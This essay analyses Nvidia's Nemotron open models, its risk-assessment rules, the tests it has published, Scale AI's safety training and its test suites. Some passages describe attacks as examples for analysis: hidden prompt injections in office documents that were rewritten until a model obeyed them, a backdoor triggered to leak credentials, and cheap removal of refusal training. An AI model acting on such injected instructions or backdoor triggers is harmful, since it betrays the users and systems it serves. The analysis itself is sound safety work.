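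The number format has the clearest connection to Nvidia's hardware. Storing each of a model's weights in fewer bits saves memory and time. Nvidia's engineers describe its four-bit format, NVFP4, in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Each four-bit value can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. To represent other numbers, NVFP4 divides the weights into blocks of 16, and the chip multiplies the values in each block by that block's scale factor. An open standard, MXFP4, works similarly but uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors.

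Suppose the largest weight in a block is 7. With a scale factor of 2, MXFP4 has to round 3.5 to 3 or 4, so the 7 becomes 6 or 8 when scaled back up. NVFP4 can use a factor of 1.125, round the result to 6 and recover 6.75. (NVFP4 also has a scale factor for each whole table of weights, which this example ignores.) The added accuracy makes it practical to train a large model mostly in four bits. A 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained this way scored 62.58 per cent on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 per cent for one trained in eight bits.

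Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips have circuits for NVFP4 and compute in it four to six times as fast as in ordinary 16-bit numbers. They are just as fast with MXFP4, the open standard, so NVFP4's advantage over it is accuracy. Catanzaro told ByteByteGo that his team trained in four bits from the start because it knew the Blackwell chips would have the right hardware. A developer outside Nvidia would have found it harder to plan for that hardware.

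A rival's chip without such circuits lacks this advantage but can still run the model. Nvidia also publishes 16-bit versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra and of the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Nemotron 3 Ultra's 550 billion weights take up about 1,100 gigabytes in 16 bits, compared with a little over 300 if all of them were in NVFP4. Somebody with another company's chips would therefore need much more memory or would have to convert the model to a different compact format. Huang told Stratechery that people who use Nvidia's technology "don't have to use all Nvidia chips", which is true, but the format makes it more likely that they will.

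### A simple rule for when to release

A simple rule shows how chip profit could change a decision. Suppose that a company cares only about money, and that it releases a model if:

> model profit + chip profit from new demand > probability of harm × cost of harm × share of that cost the company bears

The company bears part of the cost through lawsuits, fines, lost customers and damage to its reputation, and the victims and the public bear the rest. No developer decides this mechanically, and a safety framework is partly meant to prevent such decisions, but the rule shows which quantities matter.

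In an invented example, a model would earn $20 million in profit from its users, and the new chip demand it creates would earn a chip maker $35 million. The model has a 2 per cent chance of causing harm costing $5 billion, so the expected harm is $100 million. A developer with no chip business counts only the $20 million, while a chip maker that owns the developer counts $55 million.

| Share of the harm the company bears | Expected cost to the company | Separate lab (gains 20) | Chip maker (gains 55) |
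|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Releases | Releases |
| 30% | 30 | Waits | Releases |
| 60% | 60 | Waits | Waits |

The lab releases the model if it would bear less than 20 per cent of the harm, and the chip maker releases it if it would bear less than 55 per cent. If the share is between those two levels, the model is released only if the chip maker owns the developer.

The difference also affects how much risk a safety evaluation has to find to stop a release. If the company bears 30 per cent of the harm, the lab stops a release once testers put the probability of harm above about 1.3 per cent, while the chip maker stops it only above about 3.7 per cent. This can matter even if nobody falsifies a test, because estimates of such small probabilities are very uncertain, and managers with more to gain from a release have more reason to question an estimate that would stop it.

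The rule doesn't show which company is right. The expected harm is 100 in every row, so a release is worthwhile for society only if users and others gain at least 45 on top of the 55 in company profits. A useful model could easily provide that much. In that case, a lab that waits because it can't collect enough of the benefit is too cautious, and the chip maker's decision is better.

Chip sales are profitable before a chip maker buys a lab, but that profit doesn't influence the lab while it is separate, because the money goes to another company. After the purchase, one company earns both profits. Economists usually count this in favour of mergers between makers of complements, because the combined company can charge less for one product to sell more of the other. For the same reason, the company has a motive to release models sooner, which is good for the public if the models are safe.

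Publishing the weights can affect both sides of the rule. A free download may reach more users than a paid service and so create more demand for chips. Publishing the weights may also reduce the share of harm the company bears, because victims will struggle to show which model was involved if modified copies are hard to trace. In the example, a chip maker that would bear 60 per cent of the harm from an online service might bear only 30 per cent from an open-weight release, and would then go ahead with the release.

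### How much of the chip demand is new?

The chip profit of 35 is the most doubtful figure in the example, because it should include only profit from sales that would not have happened otherwise. A dominant supplier sells chips whichever model wins, so if a bank replaces Kimi with Nemotron on the same Nvidia servers, Nvidia sells nothing extra. With a 30 per cent share of the harm, the chip maker needs at least 10 in new chip profit to go ahead. If less than about three-tenths of the 35 is new, it waits, as the lab would.

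A release could even cost Nvidia money by taking customers from OpenAI or Anthropic, since both use Nvidia's chips and Nvidia has invested in both. Huang told Axios that he didn't expect this. In his view, open models introduce more people to AI, and many of them will still pay for closed services because they are more convenient and perform better.

Shortages weaken the argument further. In March, Huang told Stratechery that the industry could not double its supply of anything, whether chips or electricity. If Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes, extra demand adds little to this year's sales, though it may support higher prices and make it safer to order more chips for later years. The shortage may vary by region. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the price of renting AI chips in Asia fell after the United States closed smuggling routes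 to China, and that Nvidia is encouraging customers to run models on their own machines.

Competition from other chips has the opposite effect. Li (2026) points out in *Nvidia reportedly acquires Hugging Face for US$12.9 billion* that some of Nvidia's biggest customers are developing their own processors. Google runs its Gemini models on chips it designed. If a company switches from Gemini to Nemotron on Nvidia servers, Nvidia gains a sale even though total AI use has not grown. Nvidia's interest in open models may therefore grow as its hold on the chip market weakens.

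The seriousness of the conflict also depends on how good the model is. Tom's Hardware reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on an index of general ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9. A weaker model adds little danger, and probably little demand, because both attackers and ordinary users can choose the stronger one. The conflict would become much more serious if Nvidia built an open model clearly better than all the others, because it could attract many new users and also give attackers abilities they did not already have. Nvidia may be moving in that direction by hiring Poolside's engineers to work on Nemotron.

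### Why a chip maker might be more careful

A chip maker can survive delaying a model, but a start-up fails if it runs out of cash while it waits. The simple rule leaves out this difference. Catanzaro told ByteByteGo that the field moves so fast that every model is obsolete before it ships, and that a steady programme matters more than any single release. On that view, Nvidia could skip a doubtful model without much damage.

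Each month of delay still costs the lab about 1.7 and the chip maker about 4.6, if the profits in the example are for one year and later sales don't make up for the lost time. A company of Nvidia's size would hardly notice either sum, but the managers of the model programme might, because people judge their work by how many developers adopt it. Catanzaro told Lambert that the whole company had come together to give Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model from December 2025, more impact than its predecessors. A model programme also has to keep to its release dates for outside developers to rely on it.

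A large chip maker has more reason to be careful than a small lab because it can pay for more of the harm from a disaster. If the lab in the example is worth 500, it can lose at most a tenth of the 5,000 in harm. Its expected cost is therefore at most 10, and it releases the model to earn 20. A chip maker that can pay, and expects to bear 60 per cent of the harm, waits, so in this case buying the lab prevents the release.

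This depends on the owner having to pay. A parent company can keep a developer as a separate legal entity, and courts do not usually make shareholders pay a subsidiary's debts. A licence-and-hire deal may protect the buyer better, because the old company keeps the models it has already released. If Laguna caused serious harm, the first claim would probably be against Poolside.

Nvidia also has a large business to protect. A serious accident could lead governments to restrict data centres or chip sales, and Nvidia would suffer whichever developer caused the accident. A single lab has less reason to worry about harm to the rest of the industry. Huang told Stratechery that AI's falling popularity in American polls was "a real problem", so he is aware of the risk.

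However, he did not call for more testing. He blamed "doomers" for frightening policymakers with science fiction, though he accepted that people could have genuine concerns and give fair warnings. A company that sees public fear as the main danger may focus on reassuring people. That could delay regulation, but only better testing and safeguards make an accident less likely.

An executive's estimate of the danger may matter more than any of this. If the managers in the example put the probability of harm at 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, a company that bears 60 per cent of the cost expects to lose only 15, and both the lab and the chip maker release the model. The prospect of chip sales could influence the decision by making a low estimate seem reasonable.

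### Which facts would settle the question

A purchase adds chip profit to the developer's gain from release, but it may also raise the share of the harm that the company bears. Whether the developer becomes less careful depends on which change is larger. With the invented figures, each additional percentage point of that share costs the company 1, so a purchase makes release more attractive unless it raises the share by more than 35 points.

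Estimating the chip profit requires knowing where people run the Nemotron models they download and what they would have used instead. ByteByteGo reports that the Nemotron family has passed 100 million downloads, but download counts don't show whose chips the models run on or whether anyone uses them. A better measure would be to survey companies that adopted Nemotron about what they ran before and which chips they bought afterwards.

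How much of any harm the chip maker would have to pay for is mostly a legal question: which company owns the model, what its insurance covers, and whether a court would hold the parent company responsible. The developer's finances before the purchase also matter, because a lab with plenty of money may already have been careful, while a nearly bankrupt one probably had less to lose.

It would also help to know how Nvidia rewards the people who approve its releases. If their bonuses or targets depend on chip sales or on how widely developers adopt Nemotron, they have a direct reason to favour release. If their pay depends on neither and they can stop a launch without harming their careers, even large chip profits may have little effect on their decision.

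## How does Nvidia decide whether its own models are safe to release?

Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which has applied since August 2025, sorts models into five levels of risk. Engineering teams handle the lowest three, a business unit leader must approve models at the fourth, and the rules call for an independent committee only at the fifth. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among twelve such policies published by AI developers. Nvidia does not appear to have issued a newer version of its assessment, although it has since released its most capable model and offered jobs to most of Poolside's engineers.

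### Five levels of risk and who approves each

The procedure starts with a preliminary assessment while a product is at the design stage. It scores the model from 1 to 5 on each of its intended use, its capabilities and how independently it acts, and the highest score becomes the model-risk level. Software that recognises objects gets a low level if a shop uses it to monitor stock under human supervision, but a higher level if a hospital uses it to find surgical instruments, because a mistake could injure a patient.

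| Level | Examples of what puts a model there | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object detection, machine translation; retail | Engineers document test results |
| 2 | Text generation, speech synthesis; finance, education | Engineers document test results |
| 3 | Molecule discovery; healthcare, transport | Engineers document test results and safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| 4 | A wide variety of distinct capabilities; defence; an autonomous agent under human oversight | A business unit leader approves a detailed risk assessment |
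| 5 | A wide variety of undefined capabilities; an autonomous agent that needs no user approval | An independent committee approves a detailed risk assessment |

At levels 1 to 3, nobody outside the engineering team has to approve anything. Simkin and colleagues mention periodic reviews at level 3 but don't say who carries them out. At level 4 the decision goes to a business unit leader, who would normally be responsible for the unit's results. Because Nvidia gives Nemotron away, those results may be downloads or chip sales, and either would give the leader a reason to favour release.

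The level 5 committee is the only approver in the chain described as independent. The paper gives "NVIDIA's AI ethics committee" as an example, so another committee could presumably do the job. It doesn't say who sits on the committee, whom the members report to, or whether an executive can overrule them. The paper also mentions "separate teams tasked with risk management" that can intervene in product launches, but doesn't name them or explain how an intervention works. Both Nvidia's and OpenAI's rules leave the final decision to senior management, but OpenAI's give a board committee oversight of it, while Nvidia's give the board no role.

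The rules don't mention sales targets, bonuses or share awards for anyone in the approval chain, so readers can't tell whether any approver is free of them. The business unit leader seems the least likely to be. The rules also don't specify who assigns the level. If the product's own team does, the people who want to ship the model also determine who has to approve it.

### Which level does a Nemotron model get?

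Nemotron's capabilities could fit at least three levels. It generates text, which is a level 2 capability. It also writes software, searches the web and does office work, which looks like the "wide variety of distinct capabilities" at level 4. But Nvidia promotes Nemotron as a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to tasks Nvidia hasn't thought of, which sounds like the "undefined" capabilities at level 5. Since the highest score counts, level 2 is hard to justify. Level 4 would require a business leader's approval and level 5 a committee's, but Nvidia's rules include no guidance on how to tell "distinct" from "undefined" capabilities.

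Safeguards such as filters do not lower a model's level, but restricting its use can. A level 5 model can drop to level 4 if Nvidia tests it under well-defined conditions and then technically prevents anyone from using it outside them. Nvidia can enforce those limits on its own servers but not on weights that people have downloaded, so an open-weight level 5 model should stay at level 5.

The paper also ties level 5 to "frontier" models, defining a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". Under this definition, a company in second place never has a frontier model, however dangerous its models are. The threshold also rises whenever a competitor releases a more capable model.

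Comparing a model with its rivals can be reasonable, since publishing a model gives attackers little new if an equally capable one is already free to download. But the definition's comparison covers every existing model, including those that companies offer only online or only to selected users. Anthropic, for example, restricted Claude Mythos because of its hacking abilities. If Nvidia published the weights of an equally capable model, it would not count as a frontier model under this definition, even though the release would give those abilities to everyone.

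Simkin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier models were "not currently under development at NVIDIA". This was probably true by their definition and may still be, since Nemotron 3 Ultra scored below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on general ability. In December 2026, however, NVIDIA promised that Nemotron 4 Super would have "frontier accuracy" on tasks for AI agents, evidently using "frontier" more loosely in its marketing than in its safety rules.

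The definition matters because several of the strictest measures apply only to models that Nvidia classes as frontier. Nvidia says it will stress-test these models against extreme but plausible scenarios and initially limit access to their weights to essential staff. It lists four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and discrimination on a large scale. The list leaves out loss of human control over the model, which OpenAI includes among its severe risks, although Nvidia's preliminary assessment does take autonomy into account.

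### How the risk formula works

A model that needs a detailed assessment goes through another round of scoring. Staff describe the intended use, list the hazards, score each one, choose safeguards and then score the hazards again to see how much risk remains. The formula is:

> risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other quantities can be 0.5, 1 or 2, and higher numbers are worse. For example, a permanent hazard gets 2 for duration, and a hazard that results from a hidden fault gets 2 for detectability. The lowest possible score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

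For example, a hazard might have medium probability (3), come and go (1), develop rapidly (1), be hard to detect (1) and occur uniformly instead of in one place (1). Its score would be 3 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 12.

The paper's worked example, a model that could spread disinformation, has a hazard score of 49, which is impossible under the paper's own table. Each sum in brackets can only be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. The highest possible score is 64, and the next highest is 48 (4 × 4 × 3, or 3 × 4 × 4). A score of 49 would require both sums to be 3.5, with a frequency of 4. The number may be a mistake or left over from an earlier version of the scale.

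The mistake is small, and it occurs in a template rather than an assessment of a real product. But it is in the document's only example, and whoever checked that example apparently didn't redo the calculation. Nvidia's teams may also not use the formula often, since regular users would probably have noticed the error.

Suppose the score of 49 should be 48. The example lists three safeguards that together are supposed to reduce it to 5: blocking toxic prompts to make the hazard less frequent, limiting how fast users can send requests to slow its onset, and adding a hidden watermark to make the output easier to detect. With the values in the table, that is possible only if the prompt filter reduces the frequency from 4 (highly probable) to 1 (very improbable), for instance 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5.

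None of the three safeguards is secure once the weights are public. A user who runs the model on their own machine can leave out the filter, send unlimited requests, and use software that adds no watermark. The hazard's score then returns to its original level. Many of the other measures in Nvidia's rules, such as checking customers' identities, blocking abusive accounts and withdrawing a faulty model, also depend on the company controlling access. Simkin and colleagues concede that there are fewer ways to reduce the risk when a model is released for download, as Nemotron is.

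### What the score leaves out

The formula does not account for how many people a hazard could harm, or how badly. The first bracket, which Nvidia calls "severity", covers only how long the hazard lasts and how quickly it begins. Suppose a model has a very low probability of giving someone the help they needed for a chemical attack. The harm would be permanent, instantaneous, hidden until it happened and random, so the hazard scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A shop's chatbot that frequently misquotes the returns policy also scores 16 (4 × 2 × 2) if every other quantity is 1.

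The frequency scale has a similar problem. A daily hazard can be many thousands of times more frequent than one that happens once a century, but its frequency score is at most four times as high. The most serious risks from AI models are mostly unlikely events with very large consequences, so both features of the formula tend to make them look ordinary.

According to the paper, the exact score of a single risk means little, and the scores are meant to compare risks and help engineers make trade-offs. That is a sensible use of a rough scale, but the chemical attack and the chatbot show that the comparisons can be badly wrong. An engineer with limited time would use those comparisons to decide which hazard to fix.

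Nvidia also has no score at which it must stop a release. The paper relates the model-risk level to the maximum permissible harm but doesn't give the maximum, so approvers must decide whether a remaining score of 5, 20 or 48 is acceptable. Engineering teams choose their own safeguards because Nvidia considers it infeasible to prescribe them for so many products. The people who want to release the model therefore still have a great deal of discretion, although a numerical formula can make the decision look like a calculation.

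### How outsiders rate the rules

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. Nvidia scored 16 per cent, the same as xAI and just below the median of 18. Scores were generally low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

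Nvidia did worst on analysing and evaluating risk, scoring 11 per cent against a median of 17, even though it was one of the few companies to publish a formula. Stelling and colleagues called the formula sophisticated but found no apparent connection to concrete scenarios of how harm might occur. On governance, Nvidia scored 23 per cent against a median of 20, but it was one of eight companies that got no credit for having an executive in charge of risk. Such an executive could argue against a release without also being responsible for the product.

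These ratings measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The authors acknowledge that the scoring also involves judgment. They disclose a possible conflict of their own in a footnote, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. This doesn't affect Nvidia's score directly, but it does affect the ranking.

### Which tests has Nvidia published?

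Simkin and colleagues name several tests that could reveal dangerous abilities. One, WMDP, measures a model's knowledge of subjects related to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. They also describe attacks on models by human experts and Garak, a program that automatically tries known ways of making a model misbehave. They call Garak a "highest-priority assessment of models before release" and say that Nvidia stores all relevant data from its risk evaluation in its model cards, the information sheets that come with each model.

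The model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a fairly small model from August 2026, gives scores for general knowledge, science, coding, agent tasks, following instructions and handling long documents, but none for WMDP, Garak or any other test of dangerous abilities (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia says it evaluated the model's safety with its own content-safety dataset and another internal one, but it does not report the results. The card lists "Yes" for whether the model met Nvidia's quality standards, but its safety tables don't give the model-risk level, the hazard scores or the name of whoever approved the release.

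NVIDIA warns in the card that training the model to follow instructions has made it more susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document the model reads. The company says that without added protection, an attacker could run code on the user's system, and it advises developers to add their own guardrails. The warning is useful to careful customers, but it does not stop malicious users, who want the model to be easy to jailbreak.

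Nvidia did more safety training on Nemotron 3 Ultra, its largest model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes how engineers built simulated office tasks in which an agent reads a support ticket, résumé or medical note containing a hidden instruction. One model rewrote the instruction repeatedly until another model followed it, and the engineers kept only the attacks that worked. They then trained Ultra to finish the user's task without carrying out the hidden instruction. A program checked whether Ultra had used the tool the attack targeted. The exercise is well designed because this check requires no interpretation.

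But the engineers say they evaluated the finished model in five areas, none of which is safety: agent tasks, reasoning and knowledge, conversation, long documents and languages other than English. Nvidia also published training data, recipes and the base version of Ultra, which predates the safety training, so anyone who doesn't want that training can start from the base version. When other researchers tested Ultra as an agent for *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), it was among the most vulnerable models they tried until they added defences around it.

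Nvidia has a commercial reason to make its models resist hidden instructions, because this mainly protects the customers who run agents, and Nvidia wants businesses to adopt its models and buy chips to run them. Testing whether the models help with weapons or cyberattacks protects people who have no contract with Nvidia, so the company's reasons to do it depend more on conscience, reputation and fear of regulation. What Nvidia has published so far fits this pattern, but it may have run other tests without publishing the results. Withholding some details about weapons would be defensible.

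A full test of dangerous abilities is a large undertaking. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of one model before its release, in which 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 experts judged them. It reports that the results led to new safety training and an updated content filter. Demanding such a test for a model as small as Lightning would be excessive, but the case for requiring one is stronger for Ultra and stronger still for its successors.

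Cheaper outside checks exist too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam's developer paid the security firm Gray Swan to attack the model before deployment, with up to 200 attempts per scenario in areas including biology, chemistry and hacking. A commercial security firm and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus tested the offensive hacking abilities of another open model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Neither arrangement fully meets the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, but both reports name an outside tester, which the Lightning card doesn't.

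Nemotron 4 can't yet be compared with any of these because its first model has not been released and has no model card. Nvidia announced a set of tests called Model Risk Bench along with the family on 1 December 2026, but the announcement included no results. The card for Nemotron 4 Super will be the best evidence so far of whether Nvidia's practice has changed, since the company expects far more of this model than of Lightning.

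### What Scale AI's extra training achieved

On the day Nvidia announced Nemotron 4, Scale AI, an outside company that sells training data and safety training, published safety results for two existing Nemotron models. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how the company tested Nemotron models and then trained them further.

Scale evaluated Lightning with its own test, FORTRESS, which has 500 dangerous prompts, many of them disguised, and 500 harmless prompts that look similar. A model gets one score for the risk in its answers to the dangerous prompts and another for refusing the harmless ones, and lower is better on both. The harmless prompts matter because a model could get a perfect risk score by refusing everything.

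| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score, thinking on | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Risk score, thinking off | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Over-refusal, thinking on | 8.0% | 12.5% |

"Thinking" means the model works through the problem in writing before it answers, and users can switch it off to save time. With thinking off, the improved model was still riskier than the original with thinking on. A business that switches thinking off may therefore lose more safety than the extra training provides.

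Scale first trained the model on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts written by its own team of attackers. This lowered the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8, about half of the total improvement, without increasing refusals. The later stages lowered the score to 15.3, but the model also began to refuse more harmless requests, about 22 more of the 500. Its score on a graduate-level science test did not drop.

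Scale tested another model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, for profiling, in which a model judges people by traits it has guessed, such as their religion or national origin. For example, a company might ask for a ranking of job candidates by interview score, which is lawful, and also ask which of them are probably foreign-born. Scale wrote 260 such requests and paired each with a lawful version of the same task. Bolt originally declined 8 per cent of the profiling requests. After further training, it declined 59 per cent and still completed 99.8 per cent of the lawful versions. It declined 54 per cent in tenant screening and enforcement, which the training had not covered, so what it learned applied beyond the training examples.

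The training run for Bolt took 27 hours of chip time, or about $186 of computing. That figure leaves out the staff who designed the test and prepared the training data, who must have cost far more. Still, at that price, Nvidia is unlikely to have left this weakness in place to save on computing.

Scale AI's results show that the released models had weaknesses that a competent team could find and partly fix within months, but not that Nvidia was careless. Nvidia may not have tested for these weaknesses, or it may have known about them and decided that customers should set their own limits. A company that wants developers to adopt a model also has a reason to avoid refusals, because refusals annoy users and few users would notice a better risk score.

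The results also don't show that Lightning was too dangerous to release. FORTRESS measures how a model responds to dangerous requests, but a small model's answers might add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. The improvements in the later versions may also be easy to reverse. If $186 of computing can teach a model to refuse, a similar amount may well be enough to make it stop refusing, and anyone can try because the weights are open.

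Scale also had good reason to want a large improvement, because a poor score before its training and a good one afterwards would advertise what it sells. It chose areas where open models did badly or where no public test existed. It wrote the tests for both dangerous prompts and profiling, and supplied the training data for dangerous prompts. When the same company trains and tests a model, the model can become better at the test than at the real task. Leaving two profiling areas out of the training partly addresses this, but Scale wrote that part of the test as well.

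Nvidia and Scale have other business together. Scale published the results under "Partnerships", and the Lightning card lists a private dataset called "Scale HLE" among the third-party data that Nvidia used. The results may be accurate, and Scale reported the rise in refusals, which an advertisement could have omitted. But Scale is Nvidia's supplier and partner, and it did this work months after Lightning's release, so the results can't replace an independent test before release.

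### The safety team Nvidia is hiring

Nvidia already employs people to make its models safer. The credits of *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a smaller model that also handles images and sound, list 21 people under "Safety". They include Simkin, Derczynski and Parisien, three of the four people who wrote the company's risk rules. People who write rules benefit from knowing how engineers build the models, but this overlap also means that the same few people may be writing the rules, applying them and helping to finish the product. The credits also put "Evaluation, Product and Legal" under a single heading, though a credits page doesn't show who reports to whom.

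In July 2026 Nvidia began recruiting for a new AI Safety and Security Engineering team. The Next Web's *Nvidia is building an AI safety team*, which draws on a Business Insider report, describes a small group of senior staff who will vet AI agents before deployment and build tools that repair software flaws. It suggests that Nvidia has a commercial motive, because businesses will not give an agent access to their data unless they trust it, and every business that does so needs chips. This motive is inferred from the job adverts, as Nvidia did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

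Nvidia's advert for the team's technical leader, *Distinguished Engineer, AI Safety and Security Engineering* (2026), describes the team as "rooted in the firm belief" that open-weight models are foundational to American AI leadership and cyber defence. That belief may be correct, but if Nvidia ever asks the team whether to withhold a model's weights, it will be asking people it hired partly because they think publishing weights is good. The question may not arise for now, because the advert is mostly about finding and fixing software flaws and gives the team no authority over Nemotron releases.

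Another vacancy, NVIDIA's *Senior Technical Program Manager* (2026), posted in September, was for someone to lead safety planning for Nemotron, including the criteria for when a model is ready for release. The manager would "establish governance" for reviewing safety findings, judging how serious they are and escalating unresolved risks, and would make sure that staff document approvals, exceptions and decisions to accept a risk before release. The job also covers "frontier risks", a year after Nvidia wrote that it had no frontier models in development.

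The 2025 rules leave these parts vague, and filling them in would be a real improvement. The advert's wording also suggests that some of them did not yet exist for Nemotron in September 2026, after Nvidia had released Ultra and Lightning, although job adverts often ask people to "establish" what a company already has in some form. The manager would report findings and make recommendations to "leadership", which would presumably still decide. The job comes with Nvidia shares, as many technology jobs do, so the person who records whether a risk was acceptable would also gain when the share price rises.

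## Can safety testing stay independent when a chip maker owns the tests and the site where models are shared?

Nvidia has started publishing safety tests that businesses can use to compare models, and it will own the main site for sharing open models if regulators approve its purchase of Hugging Face. Outsiders could still test open models, because anyone can download them. But Nvidia could influence which dangers people test for, which results they notice, and who can afford to run the tests.

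### Model Risk Bench and the guidance behind it

Model Risk Bench is an open collection of risk definitions, tests and training methods that Nvidia announced on 1 December 2026. It builds on guidance that Nvidia wrote with Microsoft for businesses that run open-weight models on their own computers. Microsoft introduced the guidance in October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026).

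A business that downloads an open model may get only the weights and have to add its own filters and monitoring. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that Microsoft and Nvidia sort the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias) and 30 narrower types.

Weapons, autonomy and deception don't appear in the names of the five categories. The narrower types cover at least some of this. Scale AI took "adversarial misuse" from the guidance, and that term includes asking a model for help with a weapon or an attack. "Interaction between people and AI" could include a model that misleads its user. Autonomy, in the sense of a model escaping human control, is harder to fit under any of the five categories.

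This emphasis makes sense because the guidance is for people who deploy a model after its developer has released it. A business that wants a model to process invoices needs to know whether it will leak customers' data, and has little reason to ask whether it could help someone make a nerve agent. But a model can do well on everything that business cares about and still be too dangerous to release. Microsoft takes a broader view in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which cites recent "loss-of-control incidents" and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

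FORTRESS, Scale's test of how models respond to dangerous requests, doesn't measure how much a model could help someone who had trained its safeguards away, which matters more for an open-weight release.

The guidance is strongest on where a model came from. Somebody may have altered an open model before a business downloads it, so Microsoft and Nvidia advise businesses to "establish provenance before behavior". The developer signs the file with a secret key, and the business uses a matching public key to check that nobody has changed it. Testing can't replace this check. Markovic describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model, which handed over a software project's credentials whenever a particular trigger appeared in its input. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have seen nothing wrong.

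Nvidia's partners supply much of Model Risk Bench. According to IT之家, Cisco, which sells network and security products, contributed models and tools that check code, inspect an agent's requests to other software, protect personal information, trace a model's origin and filter content. Goodfire is working with Nvidia on a monitor that checks a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for signs of harmful intent. This could help when a model fails to refuse a harmful request. Scale AI wrote new tests for some risks that had no public test, according to its *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026).

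### How the author of a test can favour its own models

Whoever writes a safety test can favour a model without faking results, most simply by choosing which risks to include. The invented example below shows the percentage of cases that each of two models handles safely on four tests.

| Risk | Chip maker's model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking personal data | 95 | 85 |
| Wasting computing time | 91 | 71 |
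| Helping with a weapon | 60 | 90 |
| Deceiving the user | 70 | 86 |

If the author tests only for data leaks and wasted computing, the chip maker's model averages 93 to the rival's 78. With all four tests, the rival averages 83 to the chip maker's 79. The scores are accurate in both cases, and the author may not intend the advantage. Engineers tend to write tests for problems they have been working on, which they are also most likely to have fixed in their own model.

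Whether a model passes also depends on where the pass mark is set. After Scale's extra training, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt declined 59 per cent of requests to profile people. It would pass if the mark were 50 per cent and fail if it were 75, and a test author who has already seen the score can pick either. Scale reported the score without a pass mark, which is honest but leaves customers to guess whether 59 per cent is good enough. It would be more useful if the author published a pass mark before running the test.

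Nvidia intends businesses to use Model Risk Bench in a cycle of testing a model, training it to correct the weaknesses, and testing it again. That is a sensible way to repair a model, but the second score is weaker evidence about dangers that nobody trained for, especially if one company writes both the training examples and the test questions, as Scale did.

Keeping some test questions secret helps safety testing stay independent. Scale AI wrote more than 1,010 dangerous prompts for FORTRESS and published 500 of them. Its result for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning also comes from 500 prompts, so Scale probably used the public ones. A score on the secret prompts would be more convincing. Scale took more care when it separately trained Lightning to do research on the web. It checked more than 54,000 runs for web pages that copied the answers to its tests and blocked the pages it found, and the model's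 improvement remained.

Scale wrote that its training put Lightning ahead of many leading models on the FORTRESS leaderboard, which Scale also runs. But Scale had trained Lightning against this kind of prompt, so the comparison shows little about how the other models would do after similar training. It is fairer to compare the models as their developers released them, and Scale reported that in this comparison Lightning gave fewer harmful answers than two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash.

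Whoever writes a test also controls when the results come out. Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench in the same press release as its new models, and Scale published Nemotron's improved scores the same day. It is unclear how long competitors had to prepare. Nvidia called the suite new in December, but according to Scale it came out alongside the October guidance, which would have given competitors about six weeks. Scale had time to write tests, train two Nemotron models and describe the results.

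None of this shows that Nvidia chose the risks or the date to make its models look good, and some of the results are unflattering. Scale found that Lightning pointed out a missing fact only 37 per cent of the time with thinking switched off. Another of its tests hides instructions that make a model waste tokens. Training raised the share of these instructions that Bolt ignored from 47 to 93 per cent, which cut the cost of running it by more than 70 per cent. A chip maker that only wanted to sell more computing time would have little reason to promote that result.

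### What Hugging Face controls

Hugging Face hosts both models and many of the tests that people run on them. More than 200,000 companies use the site to find, evaluate, adapt and run models, according to NVIDIA's announcement of the purchase. The site also holds 500,000 datasets, some of which are safety tests. For example, Scale AI is publishing DistressBench there, which it wrote with clinicians to test how models respond to people in crisis.

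The site's owner can remove a model. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which its creator had trained on posts from an abusive message board. People who already had the model could keep using it, but removal from the main site makes a model harder to find. After the purchase, Nvidia will make the final decision on removals. If a researcher reports that a Nemotron model gives dangerous help, Nvidia will be judging a complaint about its own model. Removing a competitor's model after a complaint might be the right decision, but it might also win users for Nemotron, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason mattered more.

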